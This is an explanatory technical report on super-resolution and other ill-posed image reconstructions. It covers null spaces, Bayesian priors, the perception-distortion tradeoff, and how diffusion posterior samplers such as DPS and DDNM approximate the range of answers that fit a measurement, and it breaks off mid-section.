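# Super-resolution and other ill-posed reconstructions: how to report the range of answers that fit the data

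## Why one low-resolution image has many high-resolution explanations

Super-resolution estimates a detailed image from one or more coarser ones. Photographers use it to enlarge pictures, radiologists to sharpen quick scans, and climate scientists, who call it downscaling, to estimate local weather from coarse model fields. The term also covers microscope techniques that get past the diffraction limit of light, but this report is about detail that a sensor's pixels, or another instrument's limited readings, did not record.

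Many different scenes produce the same low-resolution image, so calculation alone can't recover the lost detail. A program that returns one sharp picture has picked one of those scenes, based on assumptions about what scenes look like. The simplest assumption is that images are smooth. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, pointed out that any smoothness assumption gives overly smooth results at large enough magnifications. They proposed learning what particular classes of scene look like, and got far better results on faces and text. Later systems learn from much larger collections of images and produce sharper output, but part of the sharpness comes from the training images. Anyone who wants an error bound has to know which part of the sharpness that is.

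### The measurement and what it leaves out

The usual starting point is one equation:

y = Ax + n

Here x is the unknown high-resolution signal, as a long list of pixel values, y is the measurement and n is noise. A is the forward operator, the known process that turns the true signal into the measurement. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) describes image formation in a camera, where the optics blur the scene, each pixel adds up the light over its area, the sensor samples the result on a grid, and noise and in-camera processing follow. For brain scans with thick slices, *SIINR* (Hendriks, Consagra and colleagues, 2026) models each thick voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as a weighted sum of the finer voxels inside it. For most purposes below, A can just average blocks of pixels.

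Averaging 8×8 blocks reduces one channel of a 256×256 image to 32×32, so 65,536 unknown pixel values become 1,024 measured numbers. Each block's 64 pixels share one known average, which leaves 63 independent directions in which they can vary without changing it. Across all 1,024 blocks, x can therefore change in 64,512 independent directions, more than 98% of the total, without affecting the noise-free measurement.

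Together these invisible changes make up the null space of A, the set of all v with Av = 0. For any such v,

A(x + v) = Ax

and the signals x and x + v therefore give the same noise-free measurement. Starting from one solution, you can add null-space changes of any size and get infinitely many more, most of which look like static. The feasible set is smaller. It holds only the realistic signals that could have produced the measurement.

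### Four pixels with a mean of 10

The smallest useful example has one coarse pixel that averages a 2×2 block and records exactly 10. Its null space has three dimensions and consists of all changes that sum to zero over the block. Suppose that scenes of this kind contain only two patterns, equally common. With a semicolon between the rows, they are:

- bright left column: (20, 0; 20, 0)
- bright right column: (0, 20; 0, 20)

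Each pattern has a mean of 10. Their difference, (20, −20; 20, −20), sums to zero and so lies in the null space. Many other blocks, such as (40, 0; 0, 0) and (7, 13; 12, 8), also have a mean of 10, but they never occur in these scenes, so the feasible set has only two members. No processing of the number 10 can determine which of the two produced it.

### Missing information and unstable information

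The mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out the standard test for such problems in 1902. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) gives a version in which a problem is well-posed if a solution exists for every possible measurement, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

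Super-resolution from a single image has no unique solution because there are fewer measurements than unknowns. For the same reason, some array of pixel values will usually match whatever the sensor recorded. But if only realistic signals are allowed, there may be no exact match. In the four-pixel example, noise might change the reading to 10.3, which neither pattern matches exactly. Modeling the noise and accepting an approximate match solves this.

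A reconstruction can be unstable in practice even when the solution is unique. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, consider a system with as many measurements as unknowns and an exact inverse, but with an enormous ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of A, called the condition number. Inverting the noisy data gives x + A⁻¹n, and the noise term A⁻¹n can swamp x. Suppose an instrument passes a coarse feature at full strength and a fine feature at one thousandth. Restoring the fine feature means multiplying both it and its noise by 1,000, so an error of 0.01 in the measurement becomes an error of 10 in the reconstruction. This sensitivity to noise is called ill-conditioning. Strictly, as Bednarski and Roith note, every linear operator on finitely many pixels is continuous, so a digital problem with a unique solution formally meets Hadamard's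 stability condition. But if the condition number is large, small measurement errors can still ruin the reconstruction.

A null space and a large condition number are easy to confuse because both make fine detail untrustworthy. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) distinguishes them. With a null space, infinitely many settings of the unknowns produce identical data, whereas with a large condition number the answer may be unique in theory but still useless in practice. The difference matters when deciding whether to collect more data. Averaging a hundred repeats of the same exposure cuts random noise tenfold, which helps with an ill-conditioned problem. Averaging a hundred repeats of the four-pixel measurement gives a more precise 10, but both patterns still fit the data.

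Block averaging alone causes no ill-conditioning, because every block average comes through at the same strength. In a real camera, optical blur first weakens fine detail unevenly, so the reconstruction is both non-unique and ill-conditioned.

### What the prior decides

Probability gives a way to describe the feasible set without pretending that it has one member. The prior, p(x), is the probability of each high-resolution signal before anyone sees the measurement. The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of recording y if x were the truth, and it follows from the forward operator and the noise. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each signal once the measurement is in:

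p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The denominator only scales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−‖y − Ax‖² / 2σ²). It depends on x only through Ax. Two signals that differ by a null-space change v therefore have equal likelihoods, which cancel when you compare them:

p(x + v | y) / p(x | y) = p(x + v) / p(x)

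So the measurement doesn't change the odds along the unmeasured directions. In the four-pixel example, each pattern has a probability of one half both before and after the measurement. If the prior had come from training images with nine bright-left blocks for every bright-right one, the posterior would be 0.9 for bright-left and 0.1 for bright-right. The answer would look more confident, but the added confidence would come entirely from the training images.

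The likelihood can still distinguish patterns with different means. A third pattern, (24, 0; 24, 0), has a mean of 12. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 10 is about 3,000 times less probable under this pattern than under either of the first two, which all but rules it out. The odds between bright left and bright right do not change.

Older methods express the prior as a penalty R(x) on unlikely images and choose the x that best balances it against the misfit ‖y − Ax‖². Schönlieb and Shumaylov show that, for Gaussian noise and a prior proportional to exp(−R(x)), this x is the most probable signal under the posterior. If R penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, the four-pixel answer is the flat block (10, 10; 10, 10), a small example of the over-smoothing that Baker and Kanade described.

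For a noise-free linear measurement, a formula separates what the measurement fixes from what the prior has to supply:

x = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)z

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a substitute for the inverse that A lacks, I is the identity, and z is any signal. The pseudoinverse satisfies AA⁺A = A, so applying A to the second term gives (A − AA⁺A)z = 0, and the result matches the measurement for every z. In the example, A⁺ copies the reading into all four pixels and gives (10, 10; 10, 10), while I − A⁺A subtracts the mean of z from each of its pixels. With the bright-left pattern as z, the second term is (10, −10; 10, −10), and the sum is (20, 0; 20, 0). With the bright-right pattern, the second term changes sign, and the sum is (0, 20; 0, 20). The two answers differ only in the second term, and Qiu stresses that an algorithm with a single image can estimate that term only by adding assumptions.

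This limits a popular check on reconstructions, in which the output is blurred and shrunk again and compared with y. The comparison tests only the A⁺y term, so both patterns pass, and so does the unrealistic block (40, 0; 0, 0). *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* (Aghapour, Bayraktar and Cohen, 2026) makes the corresponding point about posterior samplers, which are programs that draw many reconstructions of one measurement. Each draw can match the data perfectly while the draws as a group have the wrong proportions. For example, a sampler that always returned the bright-left block would pass every consistency check, even though the other pattern is just as probable.

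### The same structure in other instruments

Deblurring, super-resolution, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography all use the same linear equation with different matrices. *GSNR* (2026) attributes their ill-posedness to unstable matrices, undersampling, or both, and the balance between the two varies considerably between instruments.

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies rather than pixels. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) models the scan with a forward operator that multiplies the image by each receiver coil's sensitivity, takes a Fourier transform and keeps a fraction 1/R of the frequencies, where R is the acceleration. When the scanner records every frequency, reconstruction is well-conditioned and needs little more than an inverse Fourier transform. With R = 4 and a single uniform coil, a 256×256 scan collects 16,384 of 65,536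 frequencies, and any pattern built from the other 49,152 is in the null space. Several coils with different sensitivities recover some of the lost information, which is why *UPMRI* (2025) states only that an accelerated multi-coil scan can have a null space.

Deblurring is mainly an ill-conditioned problem. A Gaussian blur does not remove any frequency completely, but it weakens the high ones until they are lost in the noise. Reversing the blur means dividing by the tiny factors that weakened them, which amplifies the noise. Schönlieb and Shumaylov compare the task to running the heat equation backwards in time. In practice, a frequency reduced to one millionth of its strength is as unrecoverable from the data as one in the null space, so it also has to come from the prior.

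Electroencephalography (EEG) source imaging, which estimates brain activity from electrodes on the scalp, is an extreme case of missing information. *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements* (2026) explains that infinitely many arrangements of sources could produce a given sensor pattern. One traditional approach is to assume that only a few small sources are active. In *CANDLE*, Suzuki, Wada and Sugiura (2026) work with 64 electrodes and 994 cortical regions, so at least 930 directions are unmeasured at every instant. Their method is based on the split above. The pseudoinverse A⁺ can carry measurement noise into the estimate, so one network first cleans the EEG signal. A⁺ then gives the measured part, and a second network supplies the null-space part.

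Both networks were trained on simulated brain activity. On simulated test subjects, where the true active region is known, the estimated region overlapped it with a Dice score of 0.48 (1 is perfect overlap), compared with 0.33 for the best competing method. That is a large gain, but the estimate is still far from recovering the source, even though the training and test cases came from the same simulator. Noise and the limits of the networks probably account for some of the shortfall, and the Dice score cannot separate their effects from that of the null space.

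### More exposures or a larger model

The null space depends on the forward operator, so adding a different measurement can shrink it. Suppose you take a second exposure with the camera shifted one fine pixel to the right. The coarse pixel now covers the right column of the 2×2 block and the column beyond it. If that second column is dark, a bright-left block gives a reading of 0 and a bright-right block gives 10, so you can tell them apart without a prior.

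Shifting does not always work, though. If bright and dark columns alternate across the whole image, every 2×2 window contains one of each and the reading is 10 whatever the shift. Fu, Litterio and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Super Resolution without Image Priors*, analyse these blind spots and remove them by also varying the pixel size, for instance with a zoom lens. In one dimension, subtracting the sum over two neighbouring pixels from the sum over those two and a third gives the value of the third. Two pixel sizes are not enough for images. The paper gives a non-uniform 4×4 pattern in which every 2×2 window and every 3×3 window has the same sum as in a uniform block. With three sizes, no two of which share a common factor, the reconstruction is unique and stable.

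To demonstrate this, Fu and colleagues took a camera with 13-micrometre pixels and merged them into squares 17, 18 and 19 pixels wide. From the shifted coarse images, they recovered fine structure comparable to what the original pixels record. Squares k pixels wide require k² shifted images, or 974 in total for the three sizes, and the scene must stay still throughout. By their lower bound, the mean squared error is at least k²/3 times that of measuring directly with the small pixels, or about 96 times for k = 17. Repeated measurements can reduce the added noise, but they could not have resolved the original ambiguity. *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning* (Khateri, Vasylechko and colleagues, 2025) describes a related technique that combines stacks of thick slices taken at different orientations, where each stack supplies detail that the others lack.

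A larger network does not change the forward operator. Qiu states that if two images give the same observation, neither depth nor attention nor parameter count can restore uniqueness. A network that returns one image computes a function of the observation y. In the four-pixel example, y is 10 in both cases, so the network gives the same output for both, and over many such blocks it is right at most half the time.

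Larger networks do often restore detail better, because they can learn a more accurate prior and use more of the surrounding picture. If bright-left blocks tend to sit beside a certain kind of edge, the neighbouring coarse pixels provide evidence about the block, and the odds might move from 50:50 to 95:5. This improvement holds as long as new scenes resemble the training images, but for an unusual lesion or an unfamiliar script, the learned association between the edge and the block may be wrong. The measurement cannot correct that error along the null space, so the network can return a hallucination, which is realistic detail absent from the true signal, even when its output matches every number the sensor recorded.

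## Choosing what to deliver: one image, several images or intervals

A posterior over 65,536 pixel values is too large for anyone to inspect, so a program has to reduce it to one image, a handful of images or an interval around a number. The best choice depends on what the user will do with the output and what each kind of mistake costs. Decision theory expresses that cost as a loss L(x, a), the penalty for delivering a when the truth is x. Qiu gives the resulting rule, which is to deliver whatever minimises the expected loss given the measurement:

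δ(y) = arg min_a E[L(X, a) | Y = y]

Capital X and Y are the signal and the measurement, treated as random quantities, and E is an average over the posterior. Two users with the same posterior but different loss functions should get different outputs.

### What different losses call for

Squared error is the usual loss in image restoration. Write m for the posterior mean. For any image a,

E[‖X − a‖² | y] = E[‖X − m‖² | y] + ‖m − a‖²

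The cross term vanishes because X − m averages to zero. Only the last term depends on a, and it is zero when a = m, so the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error.

In the four-pixel example, where bright left and bright right are equally probable, the mean is the flat block (10, 10; 10, 10). Every pixel is off by 10 whichever pattern is true, so the squared error is 100 per pixel. No other output has a lower expected squared error, but this block never occurs in the scenes. A random posterior sample is always one of the two real patterns. It has zero error half the time and is off by 20 at every pixel otherwise, for a squared error of 400 per pixel, so its expected squared error is 200 per pixel.

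If every wrong image counts as equally bad, the best choice is the most probable image. With nine-to-one odds for bright left, that is the bright-left block. Always returning it gives an average squared error of 40 per pixel, compared with 36 for the mean and 72 for a random sample. It looks realistic and has a low error, but the user never learns about the other pattern. When there are many possible images, the most probable one can also be very unrepresentative. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) added noise to a set of images in which one in eleven was blank and the rest were handwritten digits. Each particular digit image had a prior probability of only 1 in 59,400, so as the noise increased, the most probable answer was increasingly often a blank.

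One kind of error can also be much worse than the other. If missing a lesion is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to raise the alarm whenever the probability of a lesion exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. At that probability, the posterior mean shows the lesion at 5% of its true contrast, which few readers would notice. A set of posterior samples shows it at full contrast in some images, and the fraction of samples containing it estimates its probability. But with only five samples, there is a 77% chance that none shows the lesion, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance that at least one does.

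A measurement claim needs an interval for the specific quantity being measured. In the original example, with even odds, a 90% interval for the top-left pixel must run from 0 to 20, while the block's mean is exactly 10. The contrast between the columns is 20 in both possible scenes, but measuring it on the flat block gives 0. Calculating the quantity on each sample before summarising the results avoids this error. The interval's reliability still depends on the quality of the samples, although conformal calibration can adjust its width using held-out cases with known truth.

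### Why a random sample has twice the minimum error

The 100 and 200 in the example illustrate a general result that Blau and Michaeli proved. Let X̂ be a random draw from the posterior. Once y is known, X and X̂ are independent and have the same distribution, with mean m. Expanding the squared difference gives

‖X − X̂‖² = ‖X − m‖² + ‖X̂ − m‖² − 2(X − m)·(X̂ − m)

The last term averages to zero because the two draws are independent. The first two have the same average because the distributions are the same. Therefore

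E‖X − X̂‖² = 2 E‖X − m‖²

A single draw from the true posterior has twice the minimum expected squared error, for any forward operator, noise and prior with finite variance. Doubling the squared error lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the standard accuracy score for images, by 3 dB. Averaging K independent draws reduces the expected error to (1 + 1/K) times the minimum, so ten draws come within 10% of it, but averaging also blurs the image.

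The result also means that squared error is a poor way to rank posterior samplers. A sampler that pulls all its draws towards the mean scores better than a correct one, even though its draws vary too little.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli distinguish two properties of a restoration algorithm. Distortion is the average difference between its outputs and the originals, by squared error or any other measure. Perceptual quality is how closely the distribution of its outputs matches the distribution of real images. They motivate the second definition with a guessing game, in which an observer sees either a real image or an output, with equal odds, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer succeeds with probability

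½ + ½ d_TV(p_X, p_X̂)

where d_TV is the total-variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the four-pixel example, this observer always spots the flat block and can only toss a coin over a posterior sample.

The tradeoff is the curve of the best perceptual quality available at each level of distortion:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

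Here Δ is the distortion measure and d is a distance between distributions, so a lower P means more realistic output. P(D) never rises as D grows, because every algorithm that meets a strict error limit also meets a looser one. For most common choices of d the curve is also convex, so near the minimum error, reducing the error slightly further makes the output much less realistic.

Replacing squared error with a measure closer to human vision may not remove the tradeoff between distortion and realism. By a second theorem, if a distortion measure has a unique best output, minimising it cannot keep producing a realistic distribution when the problem changes slightly. The tradeoff can still be milder for some measures than for others, and Blau and Michaeli found it milder for those that compare image content rather than pixels.

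They also plotted 16 super-resolution algorithms on a fourfold enlargement task. None combined the lowest distortion with the best realism, and among the algorithms that came closest to doing so, better realism went with more distortion. The most realistic algorithms had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate, about what the factor of two predicts. *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) reports a similar pattern for compressed pictures of bedrooms, where realism scores began to level off after a PSNR loss of about 3 dB.

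### Realistic images with less than twice the error

Posterior sampling produces realistic images with twice the minimum mean squared error, but other methods can sometimes produce them with less error. For example, suppose a number X is measured as Y = X + N, where X and the noise N are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean, Y/2, has a mean squared error of 0.5, and a posterior sample has an error of 1. The estimate Y/√2 has exactly the same distribution as X, because its variance is also 1, but its error is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. That is about 0.09 above the minimum, compared with 0.5 for posterior sampling.

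Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the whole curve for squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism. That distance is the root-mean-square change needed to turn one collection of images into the other. If the posterior mean has error D* and lies a distance P* from the real images, the least error at distance P is

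D(P) = D* + (P* − P)² for P ≤ P*

To reach P = 0, a program computes the posterior mean and then uses optimal transport, which moves the collection of mean images onto the collection of real ones with the least total change. Blending the result with the posterior mean gives every intermediate point. In the four-pixel example, D* is 100 and P* is 10, so a half-and-half blend such as (15, 5; 15, 5) has an error of 125. By Wasserstein distance, the blend is halfway between the posterior mean and a real image, but an observer who knows the two real patterns could still tell every time that it isn't real.

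Freirich and colleagues show that no method can improve on posterior sampling when every direction in the signal is either fully recovered or not recovered at all. The four-pixel example meets this condition, but they expect most practical problems do not.

*Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) turned the theory into a working method. One network predicts the posterior mean, and a second learns to transform that blurred image gradually into a realistic one. Compared with those from posterior samplers of the same architecture, the method's images had lower error on most tasks without looking less realistic. On 3,000 artificially degraded faces, it had the best PSNR of 11 methods (26.37 dB) and the best score on a standard measure of realism. The method with the next-best realism score had a PSNR of 24.80 dB.

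Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* that when the measurement is noise-free, only the posterior sampler produces outputs that always match the measurement and have a perfectly realistic distribution.

A variation on the four-pixel example shows what goes wrong. Suppose half of all blocks have a reading of 10, with even odds between the two patterns. The other half have a reading of 11, with nine-to-one odds for (22, 0; 22, 0) over (0, 22; 0, 22). Posterior sampling has an error of about 144 per pixel, and the least-error realistic method about 125. The second method has a lower error because it never shows a bright right column for a reading of 11. It shows (0, 22; 0, 22) for some readings of 10 instead, where doing so adds less error. Every pattern still appears with the right overall frequency, but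 one output in ten has the wrong mean. A user with a reading of 11 never sees an alternative that has a 10% chance of being true, and for someone searching for alternatives, the lower error does not make up for that.

By the same theorem, a program that matches the measurement cannot be perfectly realistic if it always returns the same image for the same input. It can come close only by varying its output sharply from one input to the next, so that its outputs cover the range of real images. In experiments by Ohayon and colleagues, such networks were highly sensitive to tiny changes in the input, and training them to be stable made their outputs less realistic. Networks with random outputs kept their realism under the same training.

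### Does realism increase uncertainty?

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, argue that greater realism brings greater uncertainty as well as greater error. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, which converts the entropy h of a distribution over d pixels into a variance:

N(X | Y) = (1/2πe) exp(2h(X | Y)/d)

N(X | Y) measures the inherent uncertainty of the problem, and N(X̂ − X | Y) measures the uncertainty of a method's error. For a Gaussian posterior with a fixed covariance, N(X | Y) is the geometric mean of the variances along the posterior's principal directions.

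The paper's main theorem is that a perfectly realistic method has at least twice the inherent uncertainty. For less realistic methods the lower bound is η(P) · N(X | Y), where P is the permitted departure from realism and η falls from 2 towards 1 as P grows. The proof for perfect realism is short. The error is the difference between two independent posterior draws, and the entropy power of a sum or difference of independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Another theorem shows that the squared error per pixel is at least the entropy power of the error, so the bound on uncertainty also bounds the error. The paper states this for unbiased methods, but bias only adds to the squared error.

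The result depends heavily on how Cohen and colleagues define realism. They compare outputs with real images separately for each measurement, so perfect realism means posterior sampling. *Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression* (2023) illustrates this stricter standard with handwritten digits. If the extra information is that the digit is a 2, the output has to look like a 2, not just like a realistic digit. Under Blau and Michaeli's looser definition, the doubling can disappear. In the single-number example, Y/√2 has the right overall distribution and is fully determined by Y, so its error has an entropy power of 0.5, the same as the posterior mean's.

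Entropy power also measures how variable the error is, not how large it is, so a program that always returned a black image would have the lowest possible uncertainty. And if the measurement determines any direction exactly, as noise-free block averaging does, the geometric mean is zero and the bound is uninformative, however large the null space. The theorem is informative when noise leaves some uncertainty in every direction.

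Cohen and colleagues compared 16 methods on fourfold super-resolution. No method had both high realism scores and low uncertainty, and uncertainty rose with error. They also varied the randomness of a diffusion model that filled in missing parts of images. The trends were similar, but uncertainty varied by only about 3% across the settings.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so the main comparisons use an upper bound, the geometric mean of the singular values of the error covariance. Squared error depends largely on the same matrix, so some of the agreement between uncertainty and error comes from how they are calculated. Direct entropy estimates on 9×9 patches gave similar trends. A later paper, *CHEM* (2025), adds that the measure evaluates a model as a whole and cannot show which parts of an image are likely to be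 false.

The work shows that errors in true posterior samples vary more than errors in the posterior mean, but it does not show that the sharper of two images always contains more invented detail.

### When a sharp image is enough

When images are meant for viewing, inventing detail can be the purpose of the software. *FixAnything* (2026) cleans up computer-rendered views of three-dimensional scenes, including areas that no input photograph shows. It counts invented content as a failure only when it contradicts the photographs. For someone who wants to look around the scene, leaving those areas blurred or empty would be no more truthful. Running the software several times can also indicate which pixels are less reliable. Across five runs with different random seeds, the quarter of pixels that varied least had a PSNR of 25.7 dB, compared with 14.4 dB for the quarter that varied most.

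Sharp output can help with recognition when all plausible images belong to the same category. A recogniser trained on real scenes would correctly detect a stripe in every posterior sample of the four-pixel block, but might well miss it in the flat mean. It would identify which side is bright correctly only half the time.

PULSE, a face-enlargement program that Menon, Damian and colleagues published in 2020, showed the public what happens when people confuse these questions. It searched the outputs of a face generator for a sharp face that matched the input when shrunk. Different starting points could lead to different faces for the same input. That summer, someone ran a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama through PULSE and got the face of a white man, and the result spread widely online. The face was realistic and roughly fitted the pixels, but the generator's training images had influenced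 which face PULSE produced. The developers described the faces as imaginary people and warned against using them for identification.

Newer methods can still get texture wrong. In a super-resolution example from *OTTER* (2026), every method compared, including the paper's own, produced surface patterns that differed from the real ones.

Even a correct sharp image is incomplete for quantitative work, because it doesn't show how far a measured width or temperature could be from the truth. Qiu accepts weakly constrained detail in visual media but considers it unsuitable for measurement, medicine, remote sensing or the preservation of evidence. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) lets users choose a low-distortion setting when fidelity matters, but still calls for validation before high-stakes use. A low-distortion image has a smaller average error, but a scientist also needs to know how large the error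 could be for the quantity being measured.

| User | Question | Output | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer or film editor | Does it look natural? | One sharp, realistic image | Someone later treats invented detail as a record |
| Analyst who needs accurate pixel values | Which values have the least average squared error? | Posterior mean | Uncertain structures fade, and contrasts measured on the image are too small |
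| Operator of a recognition system | Which category is it? | Category probabilities from many samples | One sharp sample makes a guess look certain |
| Radiologist or investigator | What else could explain this measurement? | Several posterior samples | A small set misses a rare but important alternative |
| Scientist reporting a number | How large is it, and how far off could it be? | An estimate and interval for that number | The interval contains the truth less often than stated |

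## Producing a set of plausible reconstructions

Category probabilities, alternative images and intervals all require a program that can draw many reconstructions of one measurement. You can train a generator on pairs of high-resolution originals and their low-resolution measurements, but it then works only for the instrument whose measurements it was trained on. You can also take a diffusion model trained only on high-resolution images and steer it with the forward operator while it runs. This works with any instrument whose forward operator you can write down, but it relies on an approximation that can give the alternatives the wrong probabilities even when every sample looks good.

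### Generators trained on pairs

A paired generator takes the measurement y and a set of random numbers u and returns an image. Different random numbers should give different images for the same y. But each training pair contains only one original, so the training data rarely contain two originals for the same measurement. The network has to learn the variation from similar measurements that had different originals.

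A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains the generator against a second network, which learns to distinguish the generator's output from real images. Generation is fast because each image takes a single pass. SRGAN, an early example from 2017, made textures more realistic but sometimes less faithful to the original, as Syarubany (2025) notes in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Super-Resolution under Gaussian Measurement Noise*. SRGAN had no random input, so it returned only one image per measurement. Adding random numbers does not guarantee variety. Developers often include a squared-error term in the training loss to keep outputs close to the originals. That term favours outputs near the posterior mean, so the generator can learn to ignore its random numbers and produce nearly identical images.

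A normalizing flow uses an invertible network, x = f(u, y). Running the network backwards recovers u from any image x, which gives the image's probability density:

log p(x | y) = log p(u) + log |det ∂u/∂x|

Training raises this density on the real originals, so the loss is large when a flow gives any of them a density near zero. This discourages collapse, but a flow must be invertible, which limits the choice of network.

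### How a diffusion model draws an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a clean image x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = a_t x₀ + b_t ε

As t increases, a_t falls from 1 towards 0 and b_t rises from 0 towards 1. The network sees x_t and estimates the clean image. Its loss is squared error, so the best estimate is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, written m(x_t). Generation then works backwards from noise:

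1. Fill an array with random noise.
2. Use the network to estimate the clean image, m(x_t).
3. Combine that estimate with slightly less noise to get the next x_t.
4. Repeat until no noise is left, typically after 20 to 1,000 steps.

Suppose the model has learned the two four-pixel patterns, bright left and bright right. At first the noise hides almost everything, and the estimate is close to the flat block (10, 10; 10, 10). By chance, the noise slightly favours one side. Successive estimates move further toward that side until the run ends at one of the two patterns. Over many random seeds, each pattern appears half the time. A network that only predicts averages can therefore produce sharp samples in the right proportions.

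The estimate also gives the score, the direction in which the log-probability of x_t rises fastest:

∇ log p(x_t) = (a_t m(x_t) − x_t) / b_t²

Conditional diffusion models, such as SR3 for super-resolution, take y as an extra input during training. The network then learns the mean of x₀ given both x_t and y, and the same formula gives the score of the posterior directly. The remaining errors come from imperfect training and the finite number of steps.

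Paired training suits an instrument that stays the same and produces many measurements, since the model only has to be trained once. It is also the natural choice when nobody can write down the forward operator but real pairs exist, such as thick-slice and thin-slice scans of the same patients. Steering suits an operator that changes from case to case. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, give the example of filling in missing parts of an image, where a paired model would have to be retrained if the missing region moved. Steering can also reuse a prior that someone else trained with far more data and computing power than a single application could justify.

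### The likelihood at intermediate noise levels

To steer a diffusion model towards a measurement, a program replaces the prior score with the posterior score. Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term is the prior score, which the pretrained network supplies. The second is the likelihood score, which pulls x_t towards images that fit the measurement. p(y) drops out because it does not depend on x_t.

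The forward operator gives p(y | x₀), the probability of the measurement for a clean image. But x_t is noisy, and many clean images could have produced it. Its likelihood is an average over all of them:

p(y | x_t) = ∫ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | x_t) dx₀

This integral generally has no usable formula, because the network gives only the mean of p(x₀ | x_t), not the full distribution. You could estimate it by running the diffusion model from x_t to the end many times, but you would have to repeat this at every step. For K runs per step and N steps, Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference*, give the total as KN(N − 1)/2 network evaluations. With 100 runs and 1,000 steps, that is about 50 million evaluations for one reconstruction.

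Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the whole distribution of clean images with a single point at its mean:

p(y | x_t) ≈ p(y | x₀ = m(x_t))

At each step, the program denoises the image as usual, applies A to m(x_t) and measures the mismatch with y. It then differentiates the mismatch with respect to x_t, back through the forward operator and the network, and shifts the image to reduce the mismatch. A setting called the guidance strength controls the size of the shift. The method works for any differentiable forward operator, including nonlinear ones.

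Gaussian approximations replace the single point with a Gaussian distribution centered on m(x_t). For a linear operator and Gaussian noise, the covariance used in the likelihood grows from σ²I to σ²I + AC_tAᵀ, where C_t is the covariance of that distribution. ΠGDM chooses C_t from the noise level alone, while TMPD calculates it from the network's derivatives. The result is exact if the prior is Gaussian and C_t is correct, but real images do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

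A small example shows how these approximations go wrong. Suppose the only two possible scenes are (20, 0; 20, 0) and (28, 0; 28, 0), with means of 10 and 14. The sensor reads 10, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, so the first pattern is almost certainly the true one. At some intermediate noise level, let w be the probability, before using the reading, that x_t came from the first pattern. The likelihood score is a multiple of ∇w, the direction that makes the first pattern more probable. The correct multiple is almost exactly 1/w, but DPS uses 64(1 − w), and a Gaussian approximation with the true variance uses 16(1 − w)/(0.25 + 16w(1 − w)).

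| Probability w of the correct pattern | Exact pull | DPS | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 64 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

When the two patterns are equally probable, DPS pulls the image towards the measurement 16 times too strongly, because it compares the reading with the block (24, 0; 24, 0), which never occurs and whose mean is four noise standard deviations from the reading. The Gaussian pull is about right in this case. But once x_t has drifted towards the wrong pattern, both methods pull much too weakly, and the prior score can carry the image to an answer that contradicts the measurement.

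### Null-space methods

For linear operators, a program can instead correct the measured part of the image directly. The Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model (DDNM) replaces each clean estimate with

D_t = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A) m(x_t)

and continues from there. If the reading is 10 and the network estimates (18, 4; 18, 4), whose mean is 11, DDNM subtracts 1 from each pixel and gets (17, 3; 17, 3). This needs no gradient through the network, but A⁺ can still carry measurement noise into the image. Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models (DDRM) use the operator's singular values to treat strongly and weakly measured directions differently.

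Aghapour and colleagues show where DDNM approximates the posterior score. For a noise-free linear measurement, the score in the measured directions has a simple exact formula, which DDNM in effect uses. In the unmeasured directions, DDNM uses the prior score, as though the measurement gave no information about them.

That can give the alternatives the wrong probabilities. In the earlier example, readings of 10 and 11 are equally common, and the probability of bright left is 50% for a reading of 10, 90% for a reading of 11 and 70% overall. In the diffusion run, the left or right outcome is determined while the noise is still about as large as the difference between left and right, which is far too much noise to distinguish a reading of 10 from one of 11. DDNM would therefore return bright left about 70% of the time for both readings, although every output would match its reading.

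### What Burns and Fridovich-Keil found

To see where samplers go wrong, you need the correct posterior at every noise level, not only at the end. Burns and Fridovich-Keil obtain it by replacing the prior with N example signals, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᴺ⁾. The integral becomes a sum, and the posterior has an explicit formula for any forward operator:

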